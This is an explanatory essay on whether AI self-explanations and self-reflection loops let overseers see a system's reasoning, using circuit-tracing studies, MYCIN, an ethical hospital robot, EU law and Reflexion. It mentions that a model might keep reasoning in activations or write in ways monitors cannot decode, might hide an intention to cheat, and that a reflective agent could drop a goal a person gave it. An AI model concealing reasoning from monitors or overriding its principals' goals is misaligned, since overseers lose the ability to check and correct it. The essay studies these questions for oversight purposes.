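# Can explanations and self-reflection make an AI system's reasoning transparent to the people who oversee it?

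## What does it mean for an AI system's reasoning to be transparent?

An AI system's reasoning is transparent to the extent that someone outside the system can find out how it reached a decision. Its overseers need this most. They are the people, or programs acting for them, who must judge whether the system's decisions and conduct are acceptable. Overseers of older software could often read the rules that programmers had written. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead learn their own procedures from large amounts of text. Anthropic's researchers admit in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that they do not understand how such models do most of what they do. Developers can ask a model to explain its decisions, or have it review its own work and feed the review into its next attempt. Both methods give the overseer text. Writers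 on the subject often fail to separate three claims about this text: that a person can read it, that it is true of the system, and that it helps someone catch a fault.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, added 36 and 59. The model reached its answer, 95, by two routes running in parallel. One route estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither result determines the answer alone, but 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

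The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. Nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying a 1, since the tens digit came from the estimate of size. The researchers also traced the "95" in the conversation and found the same components involved, so the model had not switched methods between the bare sum and the conversation.

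How far to trust the trace depends on how they made it. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for parts of the model out of units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as "ends in 6". They then drew a graph of which features influenced which others. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing features in that model, one group at a time. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the answer changed from 95 to 98, keeping its tens digit but taking the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the model gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figures. They also count three paths, including one of intermediate precision, so the two-route story is a simplification. Lindsey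 and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic estimated that even a prompt of some tens of words takes a few hours of human work.

### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A program cuts the input into tokens and converts each one into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text so that the computation at the "=" sign can use the "36" and the "59", and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, an output step turns the final activations into a probability for every token in the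 vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, write this as a composition of functions:

*F* = *lmhead* ∘ *M* ∘ *emb*

Here *emb* makes the embeddings, *M* is the stack of layers, and *lmhead* is the output step. In the addition case, one pass through *M* did all the estimating and digit-matching, so a person reading the transcript would have seen only the question and the answer, "95".

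A chain of thought is text that a model writes for itself before it gives its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones. Each token becomes input to every later step, so the text is part of the computation. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the standard design, a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the written text. A model with 48 layers can therefore do at most 48 layers of consecutive processing before it has to write something down, however long its prompt is. If it writes a hundred tokens and uses them as working memory, the longest possible chain of steps grows to 4,800 layers. The account of carrying the 1 played no part in computing the answer, because the model wrote it afterward.

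Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that on hard enough tasks some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and that people can by default understand it. They caution that other reasoning may stay in the activations, including the part an overseer would most want to see, and that a model could in principle use words in ways that no reader can decode. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer and do not directly supervise the chain of thought. This makes the chain more useful to an overseer, because it may contain things, such as an intention to cheat, that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

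How much computation a model can do before it writes anything also depends on its design. A looped model runs the same stack of layers several times for each token, so with *L* layers and *T* loops, its effective depth is *L* × *T*. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and four loops, or 192 layers of processing per token. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure this depth as a proxy for how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting it into words.

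The matter became a public dispute in September 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) described how safety researchers were alarmed by a report that Astra uses looping, and how OpenAI staff complained that the alarm was unwarranted. OpenAI had not confirmed the design, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thinks it highly likely. He also quotes the company's chief scientist as saying that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would allow only modest looping. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect a given behaviour from what the system shows, is lower than its predecessor's. Looping may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues compared small looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were systematically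 harder to monitor.

### Plausible, faithful and grounded

A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true of the system. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is very plausible because the arithmetic is right, most readers learned the method at school, and it leads to 95. A reader could check every step and still not discover that Claude used a different method.

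An explanation is faithful if it matches what drove the output, and the trace suggests that this one does not. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on which model it describes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) examined other language models and found largely independent circuits for each digit position, with signs that a separate mechanism handles carries, so "I carried the 1" might be more accurate for those models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working is also sometimes faithful. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, Lindsey and colleagues found the square root of 64 among its internal steps.

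Being grounded is a stricter requirement. A self-report is grounded if the internal process it describes caused it. Suppose that Claude 3.5 Haiku really had added by carrying. Its explanation would then have been faithful, but perhaps only by coincidence, since it might have come from the thousands of similar explanations in its training text. Lindsey and colleagues give a reason to suspect this. A model learns to explain sums by simulating the explanations in its training data, but it learns to do sums through a different process, in which training adjusts the network until the answers come out right. Nothing in either process makes the explanation match the method. Researchers could test whether a report is grounded by changing the method inside the model and asking again. A grounded report would change with the method, while an imitated one would still describe carrying the 1. A self-report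 that is both faithful and grounded is introspection in the strict sense.

### Four levels of access

An overseer's conclusions also depend on which record of the reasoning is available. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, order the possibilities by their distance from the computation:

1. **Internal computation:** activations, attention patterns and the causal paths through them.
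2. **Raw reasoning:** the tokens that the model generated before its answer, unedited.
3. **Processed reasoning:** a summary or filtered version that a provider releases in place of the raw text.
4. **User-facing explanation:** the account that appears in an interface or a report.

Anthropic's researchers could study the model's internal computation because their company owned it. Outsiders can do the same with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to run. Users of a commercial service may get only a summary or a final explanation.

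Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. A summary may omit the hesitations, reversals and self-corrections that would have helped a reader judge how firm a conclusion was, and it may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An explanation for users may also favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over accuracy. These expectations rest on reasoning rather than test results, because Li and colleagues ran their own tests only on internal computation and raw reasoning. More access does not always help. In the addition case, the researchers had asked for a one-word answer, so there was no raw reasoning to disclose, and an overseer would have had to go straight from the user-facing explanation to the activations.

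### Four properties and the evidence for them

The level of access determines what an overseer can inspect. Li and colleagues separate this from the claims that inspection can justify. They distinguish four properties, each with its own kind of evidence, and call the last one mechanistic localizability.

| Property | Question | Evidence needed | Addition case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer get at any reasoning? | A trace or explanation is available | Only the explanation after the answer |
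| Faithfulness | Does the account reflect the computation behind the output? | Activations carry the stated content, and that content affects the output | No: the traced paths include no carrying |
| Monitorability | Can a given monitor detect a given behaviour? | The monitor beats a simple baseline on new cases | Untested; a reader can check the sum but not the method |
| Localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism? | A change at a small site alters the behaviour predictably | Largely: suppressing "ends in 6" changes the last digit |

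Visibility is the easiest of these to establish and supports the fewest conclusions. It shows that a provider has disclosed something, but not whether the content is accurate, complete or useful.

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers can first train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to check whether a stated reasoning step is represented inside the model. But a model can represent a fact without using it to produce its answer, so they must also alter or remove the representation and see whether the output changes, as Ameisen and colleagues did with the digits.

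Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the text, since a specialist may find a flaw in a chain of thought that a weaker program misses. A monitor's accuracy should be compared with a baseline because, if 90 per cent of a system's answers are sound, a monitor that approves everything is right 90 per cent of the time without catching any errors. Localizability can fail even when the computation is real, if it is spread across much of the network. A failed search for a compact mechanism therefore does not show that the model's account of itself was false.

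Li and colleagues argue that evidence for one of the four properties does not establish another, though they do not claim that the properties are fully independent. They support this with two case studies, one in which a monitor failed despite some internal evidence for the stated reasoning, and one in which a monitor succeeded while faithfulness remained unverified. Confusing the properties is common. They cite a survey by Barez and colleagues in which about a quarter of papers on chain of thought treated the written reasoning as evidence that a model is interpretable, which mistakes visibility for faithfulness.

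### What overseers want explanations for

Which property matters most depends on the overseer's purpose. An overseer who wants to predict what the system will do next can be misled by a false account of its reasoning, even if every answer so far has been right. For example, someone who believed that Claude adds by carrying the 1 would watch for forgotten carries, which make a sum ten too low and occur only when there is something to carry. They might miss errors caused by a poor estimate of the sum's size, which could make the answer ten too high or too low, even when there is nothing to carry. Developers who want to correct the system need to know what to change, and a program that monitors chains of thought needs enough detail to flag an action so that someone can block or review it. A person who wants to contest a decision that affects them needs to know its actual grounds, since rebutting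 a ground that played no part changes nothing. After a failure, investigators need to know what the system was responding to so that they can assign responsibility among the developer, the operator and the user. Several of these purposes apply in medicine, where Lindsey and colleagues suggest that seeing a model's internal reasoning could help doctors combine it with their own, and could rightly lower their trust in an answer as well as raise it.

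## What would an artificial agent need in order to explain its own decisions?

In the 1970s, doctors could question a computer program called MYCIN about its reasons. Researchers at Stanford University built it to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend drugs. Its medical knowledge consisted of hundreds of if-then rules collected from specialists. Under Rule 009, for example, a bacterium that is round and Gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a particular dye in a standard laboratory test, is probably *Neisseria*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, which measures how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion.

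### MYCIN: reading back the rules

MYCIN worked backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could establish the identity and made their conditions new goals. It pursued each goal by trying more rules, asking the doctor, or both. As it worked, it recorded every goal and every rule it tried in a history tree, including why a rule had failed.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category. It listed three facts already established (the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) and printed Rule 037, under which those facts, together with an infection caught outside hospital, point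 to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up one goal and displayed Rule 003, which uses the category to work out the organism's identity. The command HOW worked in the other direction, tracing a fact to its source. When the doctor asked how MYCIN knew about the organism's use of oxygen, it cited Rule 027. For the Gram stain, it cited the doctor's own answer to question 11. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion by finding the rules that would have led to it and reporting what had blocked them.

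These accounts were faithful by construction, because the explanation program read the same rules and history tree that had produced the advice. They were also grounded, because if a specialist edited Rule 037, both the diagnosis and the explanation would change. But Scott and colleagues wrote their own knowledge of the code that decided which rule to try next into the explanation program, instead of having the program read that code. If someone had later changed the code without updating the explanation program, MYCIN could have given a false account of why it tried one rule and not another.

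A faithful explanation can also leave out what the listener most wants to know. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes this problem, which he met when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but nobody had put that into the rules, so MYCIN could not tell a student. Nor could it explain why it considered meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial, because the specialist who wrote the rule had put the conditions in that order without recording why. MYCIN tried the rules themselves in the order someone had entered them, which had no medical basis. The explanations were still accurate, because MYCIN did not use the missing reasons either. But a doctor deciding whether to follow the advice needs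 to know why a rule is good medicine as well as that the program applied it.

### A robot that decides by argument

MYCIN only gave advice, but an agent that acts on its own must also weigh its aims against moral limits, often without knowing all the facts. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) presents a theoretical decision procedure for such an agent. The agent would explain an action by giving the arguments it used to choose it.

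Their example is a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. It spends energy travelling between them, and at each decision it can either answer a request or go and recharge. The robot learns that a patient has made a request but not how urgent it is, because patients who could declare their own urgency might always claim the highest. Instead, it has probabilities for the possible tasks, which range from fetching water to resuscitation. Its knowledge, θ, therefore determines some facts but leaves a set of possible states of the world, ω, each with a probability *P*(ω | θ).

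A conventional agent would choose the option φ with the highest expected utility:

*EU*(φ | θ) = Σ *Outcome*(θ, φ, ω) × *U*(ω)

*Outcome* is the probability that the option leads to state ω, given what the robot knows, *U* is the value that the designers put on that state, and the sum runs over all states. Baum and colleagues argue that designers cannot get acceptable behaviour just by adjusting the values. Suppose the robot is beside a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to resuscitate the patient or to return to its charger, but not both, and it expects more emergencies later. Leaving can have the higher expected utility, since a charged robot may save more people. At least some ethicists would say the robot ought to save the patient. Baum and colleagues expect even those who disagree would not want a robot built to leave, because people who saw it turn away would stop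 trusting it.

They therefore add moral principles in order of rank. Each principle, ψ, picks out the options that are permissible in a given state of the world. If the task is urgent, the robot must answer. If the task is minor and would leave the robot without enough power to get back, it must recharge. Otherwise it may do either. A robot that knew the task could strike out the forbidden options and then maximise utility among the rest. The hospital robot does not know the task, so it weighs arguments in three steps:

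1. For each possible state and each principle that applies in it, the program constructs an argument: this may be the case, the principle then applies, and so these options are permissible.
2. For each option, it adds up the force of the arguments that permit it. An argument's force is the probability of the state multiplied by the relevance of the principle, a number that rises with its rank.
3. It chooses the option with the highest sum of moral force and expected utility.

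In symbols:

*force*(φ) = Σ *P*(ω | θ) × *relevance*(ψ)

*choice* = the option φ with the highest *force*(φ) + *EU*(φ | θ)

Baum and colleagues give no figures for their hospital example, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the procedure. Suppose the robot has enough charge to carry out a request but not to return. There is a 10 per cent chance that the patient needs resuscitation and a 90 per cent chance that the patient wants water. The principle in favour of answering has a relevance of 100, and the one in favour of recharging has 10. A resuscitation is worth 30 points of utility, a glass of water 2 and a full battery 2, while getting stranded subtracts 10. Answering is therefore worth 20 points in an emergency and −8 when the patient wants water.

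| | Answer the request | Recharge |
|---|---|---|
| Moral force | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Expected utility | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−8) = −5.2 | 2 |
| Sum | 4.8 | 11 |

The robot recharges, although answering has slightly more moral force. Baum and colleagues intend this result because they think it would be odd for a tiny difference in moral force to rule out an option that serves the robot's purposes far better. They are less sure that moral force and utility should be added together. In their example, an option with a force of 18 and a utility of 3 beats one with 10 and 10 if the program adds the numbers (21 to 20) but loses if it multiplies them (54 to 100).

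The program stores the whole graph of arguments. A nurse who consulted it could learn that the robot had put the chance of an emergency at 10 per cent, that the moral arguments were almost equally strong, and that the prospect of a flat battery had decided its choice. She could repeat the calculation herself and reach the same choice. She could also work out that, with the other numbers unchanged, the robot would have answered if the chance of an emergency had been above about 14.5 per cent.

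The nurse might well be appalled. One time in ten, this robot leaves a patient who needs resuscitation, which is what the principles were supposed to prevent. Baum and colleagues concede that their procedure cannot guarantee a rescue attempt whenever there is the slightest hope. Designers could give the top principle infinite relevance, so that any chance of an emergency would determine the decision, but the robot might then hardly ever recharge while requests kept coming. Two principles with infinite relevance could also conflict and leave no permissible option. A transparent decision can still be a bad one, but the nurse can see which number to object to.

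The procedure also quickly becomes unwieldy as the number of unknown facts grows. Thirty unknown yes-or-no facts give more than a billion possible states, and the program needs an argument for every principle that applies in each. Baum and colleagues suggest considering only the most probable or important cases. The explanation would still be faithful, because the decision would rest on the same shortened list. They leave open how to turn the graph into an explanation that a person would find useful.

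### Where a trained network falls short

MYCIN and the hospital robot can explain themselves because they store their reasons as separate items and use those items to decide. Their designs suggest that any agent would need to give the reasons that actually determined its decision, keep them available until someone asks, put them in terms the listener understands, and leave the listener able to dispute them.

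A trained neural network has weights, which are numbers set by training, and activations, which the weights produce for a given input, but no list of reasons that it could report. Baum and colleagues consider a robot that learned to make decisions through machine learning, and suggest that someone could construct its argument graph afterwards, from the outside. They warn that this graph might be a rationalisation that does not match the robot's true reasons, and they leave the problem to later research.

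*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes three obstacles to explaining a neural network's decisions. The network may have learned to do the task without reasoning, much as people have skills they cannot put into words. It may reason in a way that is spread across so many artificial neurons that nobody can find the steps. Or researchers may find the steps but be unable to understand them, because they are too complicated or use concepts that people lack. In response, the paper adopts a less demanding definition of a reason, under which a piece of information counts as the system's reason if it played the right part in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of it. By this definition a network can have reasons without storing any, but someone else has to discover them, usually by approximating the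 network with a simpler model.

An agent would also need to keep its reasons available after making a decision. MYCIN's history tree was still there after the consultation. Developers can save a network's activations too, but someone must still find the reasons in those numbers. A language model can give an explanation whenever someone asks, but it produces that explanation in a new computation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had carried the 1.

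Language models give explanations that are much easier to understand than MYCIN's. MYCIN handled typed questions with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns, and it answered by printing rules. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), who built a prototype explanation program, argued that such a program must fit its explanations to the needs and expertise of each user. A present-day model can explain the same diagnosis to a surgeon or to a ten-year-old, but it can do this equally well when the explanation is false.

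A decision is hardest to dispute when the stated reason for it is wrong. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, imagines a neural network that predicts whether a convict will reoffend. Age, ethnicity and criminal history correlate in its records. A second program, built to explain the network's predictions, identifies age as the decisive factor when the network actually relied on ethnicity. Because of the correlation, the explanation often predicts the network's output correctly, so it can seem like a good one. But a convict who shows that age is irrelevant in their case has not challenged the network's actual reason. In MYCIN, by contrast, a doctor who rejected a premise could trace which conclusions depended on it, and a specialist could rewrite a faulty rule.

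### Why a responsible person needs reasons

Baum and colleagues argue in a 2022 paper that leaving the final decision to a person makes an explanation from the system necessary rather than unnecessary, because the person cannot be responsible for the decision without one.

In one example, Herbert, a personnel manager, decides on job applications with the help of a program that ranks the candidates. The program marks down April, a Black woman, because of a hidden bias. A trustworthy body has accredited the program, so Herbert has no reason to suspect it, and he follows its advice. Philosophers widely hold that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Herbert knows he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. He is therefore responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

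Perhaps nobody else is responsible for it either. Many people contributed to the program, but perhaps none of them could have foreseen this result, and they may have built the least biased system that anyone could. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues argue for closing it because someone who can be blamed has an incentive to take care, and because April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, should have someone from whom she can demand an apology and amends.

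An explanation would put Herbert in a position to know whether April's race affected her ranking. If it cited her race, he would know immediately. If it cited her college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college is a historically Black one and check how the program had ranked similar candidates. He would need to know that apparently innocent facts can stand in for race, and Baum and colleagues accept that explanations will not work in every case.

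Their second argument concerns cases where the human and the program disagree. Suppose Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, but the program leaves her out. The program may be biased, or it may have found that people with her mix of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, which would be a good reason to pass her over. Without the program's reasons, Herbert cannot tell which is true, so his choice is arbitrary either way. Anyone who wants to combine an opaque system with a human decision-maker therefore faces a dilemma, because the system adds nothing when the two agree and the human has no basis for choosing between their judgments when they differ.

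One objection is that Herbert could trust whichever of them has the better track record. Baum and colleagues concede that this sometimes works, but point out that the records may be equally good or hard to establish. Their answer is convincing for hiring, because nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done, but it is weaker for tasks such as reading scans, where later tests often reveal who was right. They also allow exceptions when there is no time for an explanation, such as when a self-driving car is about to crash.

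Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert should get reasons rather than another sort of explanation, using a variation in which April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The program discounts the Yale degree and also counts the bribe as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, discounts the degree as well, but he sees a rich and well-connected family as an asset to the company. Suppose the program's only explanation is that it would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how a different input would have changed the result. Herbert cannot tell from it whether the bribe cancelled the value of the degree, counted against April in its own right, or both, and he agrees with only the first of these uses. A reason explanation would list each consideration with its role and weight, so he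 could see exactly where he disagrees with the program.

The argument shows what Herbert needs, but not whether a trained network can provide it. It works only if the explanation cites information that really contributed to the result, as Baum and colleagues stipulate. If the program is biased but its explanation is that April lacks experience, Herbert is worse off than with no explanation, because he now has a false basis for settling the disagreement. Baum and colleagues also admit that their hiring program is unrealistically simple, and that real systems may depend on thousands or millions of parameters.

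### Are people any more transparent?

Some philosophers object that all this holds machines to a standard that people do not meet. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave evidence of this human failing in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked 52 people which pair was the best. From left to right, the pairs drew 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices, so position had an effect. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

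Peters discusses later experiments on choice blindness. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. John Zerilli, Cameron Buckner and others conclude from such evidence that human decisions are as opaque as those of neural networks. They argue that if plausible reasons given afterwards are good enough from a judge or a doctor, it is unfair to demand more of a machine.

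Peters accepts the findings but thinks the conclusion overlooks what people do after giving a reason. A manager who tells an applicant that she was turned down for lack of experience takes on a commitment, and colleagues will complain of inconsistency if the manager then hires somebody with even less experience. People learn from childhood to avoid such complaints by acting in line with what they have said. A reason that was false when the manager gave it can therefore become a real cause of later decisions. The program that explains the reoffending predictions has no such effect on the network, which will keep using ethnicity even if the program repeatedly gives age as the reason.

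He finds support in follow-up studies. When Johansson's team later showed people the same faces again, those who had fallen for the switch tended to choose the face they had defended over the one they had originally picked. In another experiment, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own, and the shift in their views was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the false rating.

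These results show that giving reasons can stabilise a choice, but not that the stated reasons became the causes of later choices, as Peters's argument requires. His support for this is that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, but that could also be because they seldom check. He knows of no study that has directly compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. On his account, giving a reason makes the manager's future decisions easier to predict, but it does not reveal to an applicant the manager has already turned down the other, unstated reason for that decision.

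Peters also argues that an expert's intuition can rest on good reasons the expert has forgotten. A doctor may recognise an illness at a glance and be unable to say how, but the skill often began as explicit rules that teachers and colleagues had tested and criticised. A neural network finds its own correlations, which have no such history. Peters acknowledges that professionals absorb prejudices in training too, so human intuition is more trustworthy only where the training was sound.

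Peters's contrast applies best to the systems he had in mind, in which one program decides and another explains. A language model does both. Its explanation becomes input to everything it writes later in the conversation, so a stated reason can influence what it does next. But that influence normally ends with the conversation, and the model has no colleagues who will remember what it said last month. Peters's practical worry therefore remains. People tend to assume that someone who gives a reason will stand by it, so they may trust a machine that gives reasons in the same style, even though the assumption does not hold for it.

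### What European law requires

EU law places part of the duty to explain on the companies that make AI systems, which owe it to the organisations that use them. Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer, such as Herbert's company, is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and disregard or override it. Neither article requires every system to give reasons for each result, and Article 13 requires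 information about a system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable".

Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system that a private company has put into service before the relevant date will be exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

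Article 86 lets someone in April's position, whom a decision affects significantly and adversely, require the deployer to explain clearly what role an Annex III system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right extends to decisions a human makes based on the system's output, so Herbert's involvement would not defeat April's claim. But a deployer might explain both the system's role and the main elements of the decision without knowing why the system ranked her as it did.

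It is less clear whether she could use the right today. Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. This suggests that the right is already in force. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a deployer could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

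Data protection law already goes further when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check (case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a mathematical formula or describing every step of the computation. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

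The Court made faithfulness a legal requirement by insisting on the principles "actually applied", and it tied the explanation to the customer's right to contest the result. It also suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling customers how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. This kind of counterfactual explanation left Herbert unsure what part the bribe had played. For a trained network, though, it has a practical advantage over a list of reasons, because anyone who can run the system can change the input and check whether the explanation is true.

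## What does a self-reflection loop add, and what does it leave hidden?

Amazon once had a recruiting program that learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated by gender when rating candidates for technical jobs. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, use the case to argue for machines that can examine their own conduct. A professional recruiter can think about the social consequences of a decision and hold back, but the program had no way to do so. Herbert's hiring program has the same defect.

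In a self-reflection loop, an AI system assesses its own work and uses the assessment in its next step. This may catch some of its mistakes, and the assessments give an overseer more to read than the answer alone. But answers can improve even when the assessments reveal little about how the system reached them.

### Feedback and reflection

Many systems correct themselves without reflecting. An error signal changes what the system does next, but nothing in the system represents why the error happened. Suppose the hospital robot runs out of power in a corridor. A feedback rule could deduct points and make the robot recharge earlier from then on, but its overseer would find only that a threshold had changed. A reflective robot would also have a model of its own decision-making. It could work out that it had underestimated how much energy long trips use, simulate the day again with a higher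 estimate to check whether that would have prevented the breakdown, and leave its other settings alone. Its overseer could then read the diagnosis and compare it with the battery log.

In language models, reflection is harder to distinguish from feedback control. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step in a chain of thought as reflection only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning and evaluates or revises it, as "I may have made a mistake" does, so further calculation does not count. *CyberCorrect* (2026) instead treats self-correction as a control engineering problem, with the model as the device under control, its errors as disturbances and the request to correct them as the control input. Both descriptions can fit the same loop. Its text may read like reflection while the loop works like a thermostat, so an overseer cannot tell from the wording alone whether the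 model is reflecting.

### A design for a reflective agent

Lewis and Sarkadi start from the critic agent, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe in their standard AI textbook. Its performance element chooses actions. A critic evaluates the results against a performance standard, and a learning element uses that feedback to change how the performance element chooses. A problem generator suggests unfamiliar actions so that the agent keeps learning. The agent can improve, but it has no component for examining its own reasoning or assessing whether the standard is good.

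Lewis and Sarkadi find similar gaps in other designs. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces fake faces and another is trained to detect them. Competition between the two improves the fakes, but neither network develops a theory of what faces are like. Belief-desire-intention agents store their beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit statements, and some can choose between strategies for deliberating. Lewis and Sarkadi call this procedural reflection and consider it too narrow, because the agent does not form new concepts from its experience or use them to understand its situation.

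Their proposal puts a reflective layer on top of the critic agent. They take the layer from the learn-reason-act loop, which Kounev and colleagues designed for software that adapts while it runs:

1. **Learn:** the agent observes the world and its own behaviour, and builds models of both.
2. **Reason:** it uses the models to ask what would follow from an action it is considering, including the effects on other people and on its longer-term goals.
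3. **Act:** it lets the action go ahead, blocks it, or changes the goals that the critic applies, so that the lower layer learns something different.

The system then updates its models with new observations. The simplest version only tests what-if scenarios and blocks unsuitable actions. More advanced versions would also learn new models from experience, propose several solutions to a problem, and represent their knowledge in new forms, which would change how they reflect.

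This design would suit an overseer better than a single trained network. Lewis and Sarkadi keep the reflective layer separate partly because engineers have found such systems easier to understand and analyse, and they favour models that people can interpret. An overseer could read the self-model, see which action the agent had blocked, and rerun the simulation behind that decision. But the design is a sketch, and they say that learning interpretable models while the agent is operating in a complex environment is still an unsolved problem. A learned self-model can also be wrong. If the recruiting program had modelled itself as ranking people by experience alone, it would have found nothing wrong when it checked its own conduct. Their agent may also set aside a goal that conflicts with its others, including one that a person has just given it, so an overseer would need to be able to see when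 it does.

### Reflexion: lessons written in words

In the same year, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a working loop from language models. It has no simulation of itself, and everything it learns about its own behaviour takes the form of short written lessons:

1. **Attempt:** a language model, the Actor, tries the task, and the program records its actions and their results.
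2. **Evaluation:** an Evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a pass or a fail.
3. **Lesson:** a Self-Reflection model reads the attempt, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. **Memory:** the program stores the lesson, usually keeping only the latest one to three.
5. **New attempt:** the Actor starts again with the stored lessons in its prompt.

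The loop repeats until the Evaluator accepts an attempt. The models' weights never change, so whatever the agent learns between attempts is in text that a person can read.

Shinn and colleagues tested the loop on 134 household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer, in AlfWorld, a simulated world that the agent explores through text. Agents often failed because they acted as if they were holding an object they had never picked up, and continued for many steps without detecting the mistake. The most successful version replaced the Evaluator with a simple hand-written rule. Under this rule, an attempt counted as a failure if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. This version completed 130 of the 134 tasks over a series of trials. A comparison agent that restarted under the same rule but wrote no lessons stopped improving after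 six or seven trials.

In a second experiment, with questions about Wikipedia articles, showing the model a written lesson along with its previous attempt raised accuracy by 8 points over showing it the attempt alone. Reflexion's lessons therefore influence what the agent does next, unlike many explanations given after the fact. But a lesson can help even if it misdiagnoses the earlier failure. For example, advice to search every drawer can help an agent find the spatula whatever caused that failure.

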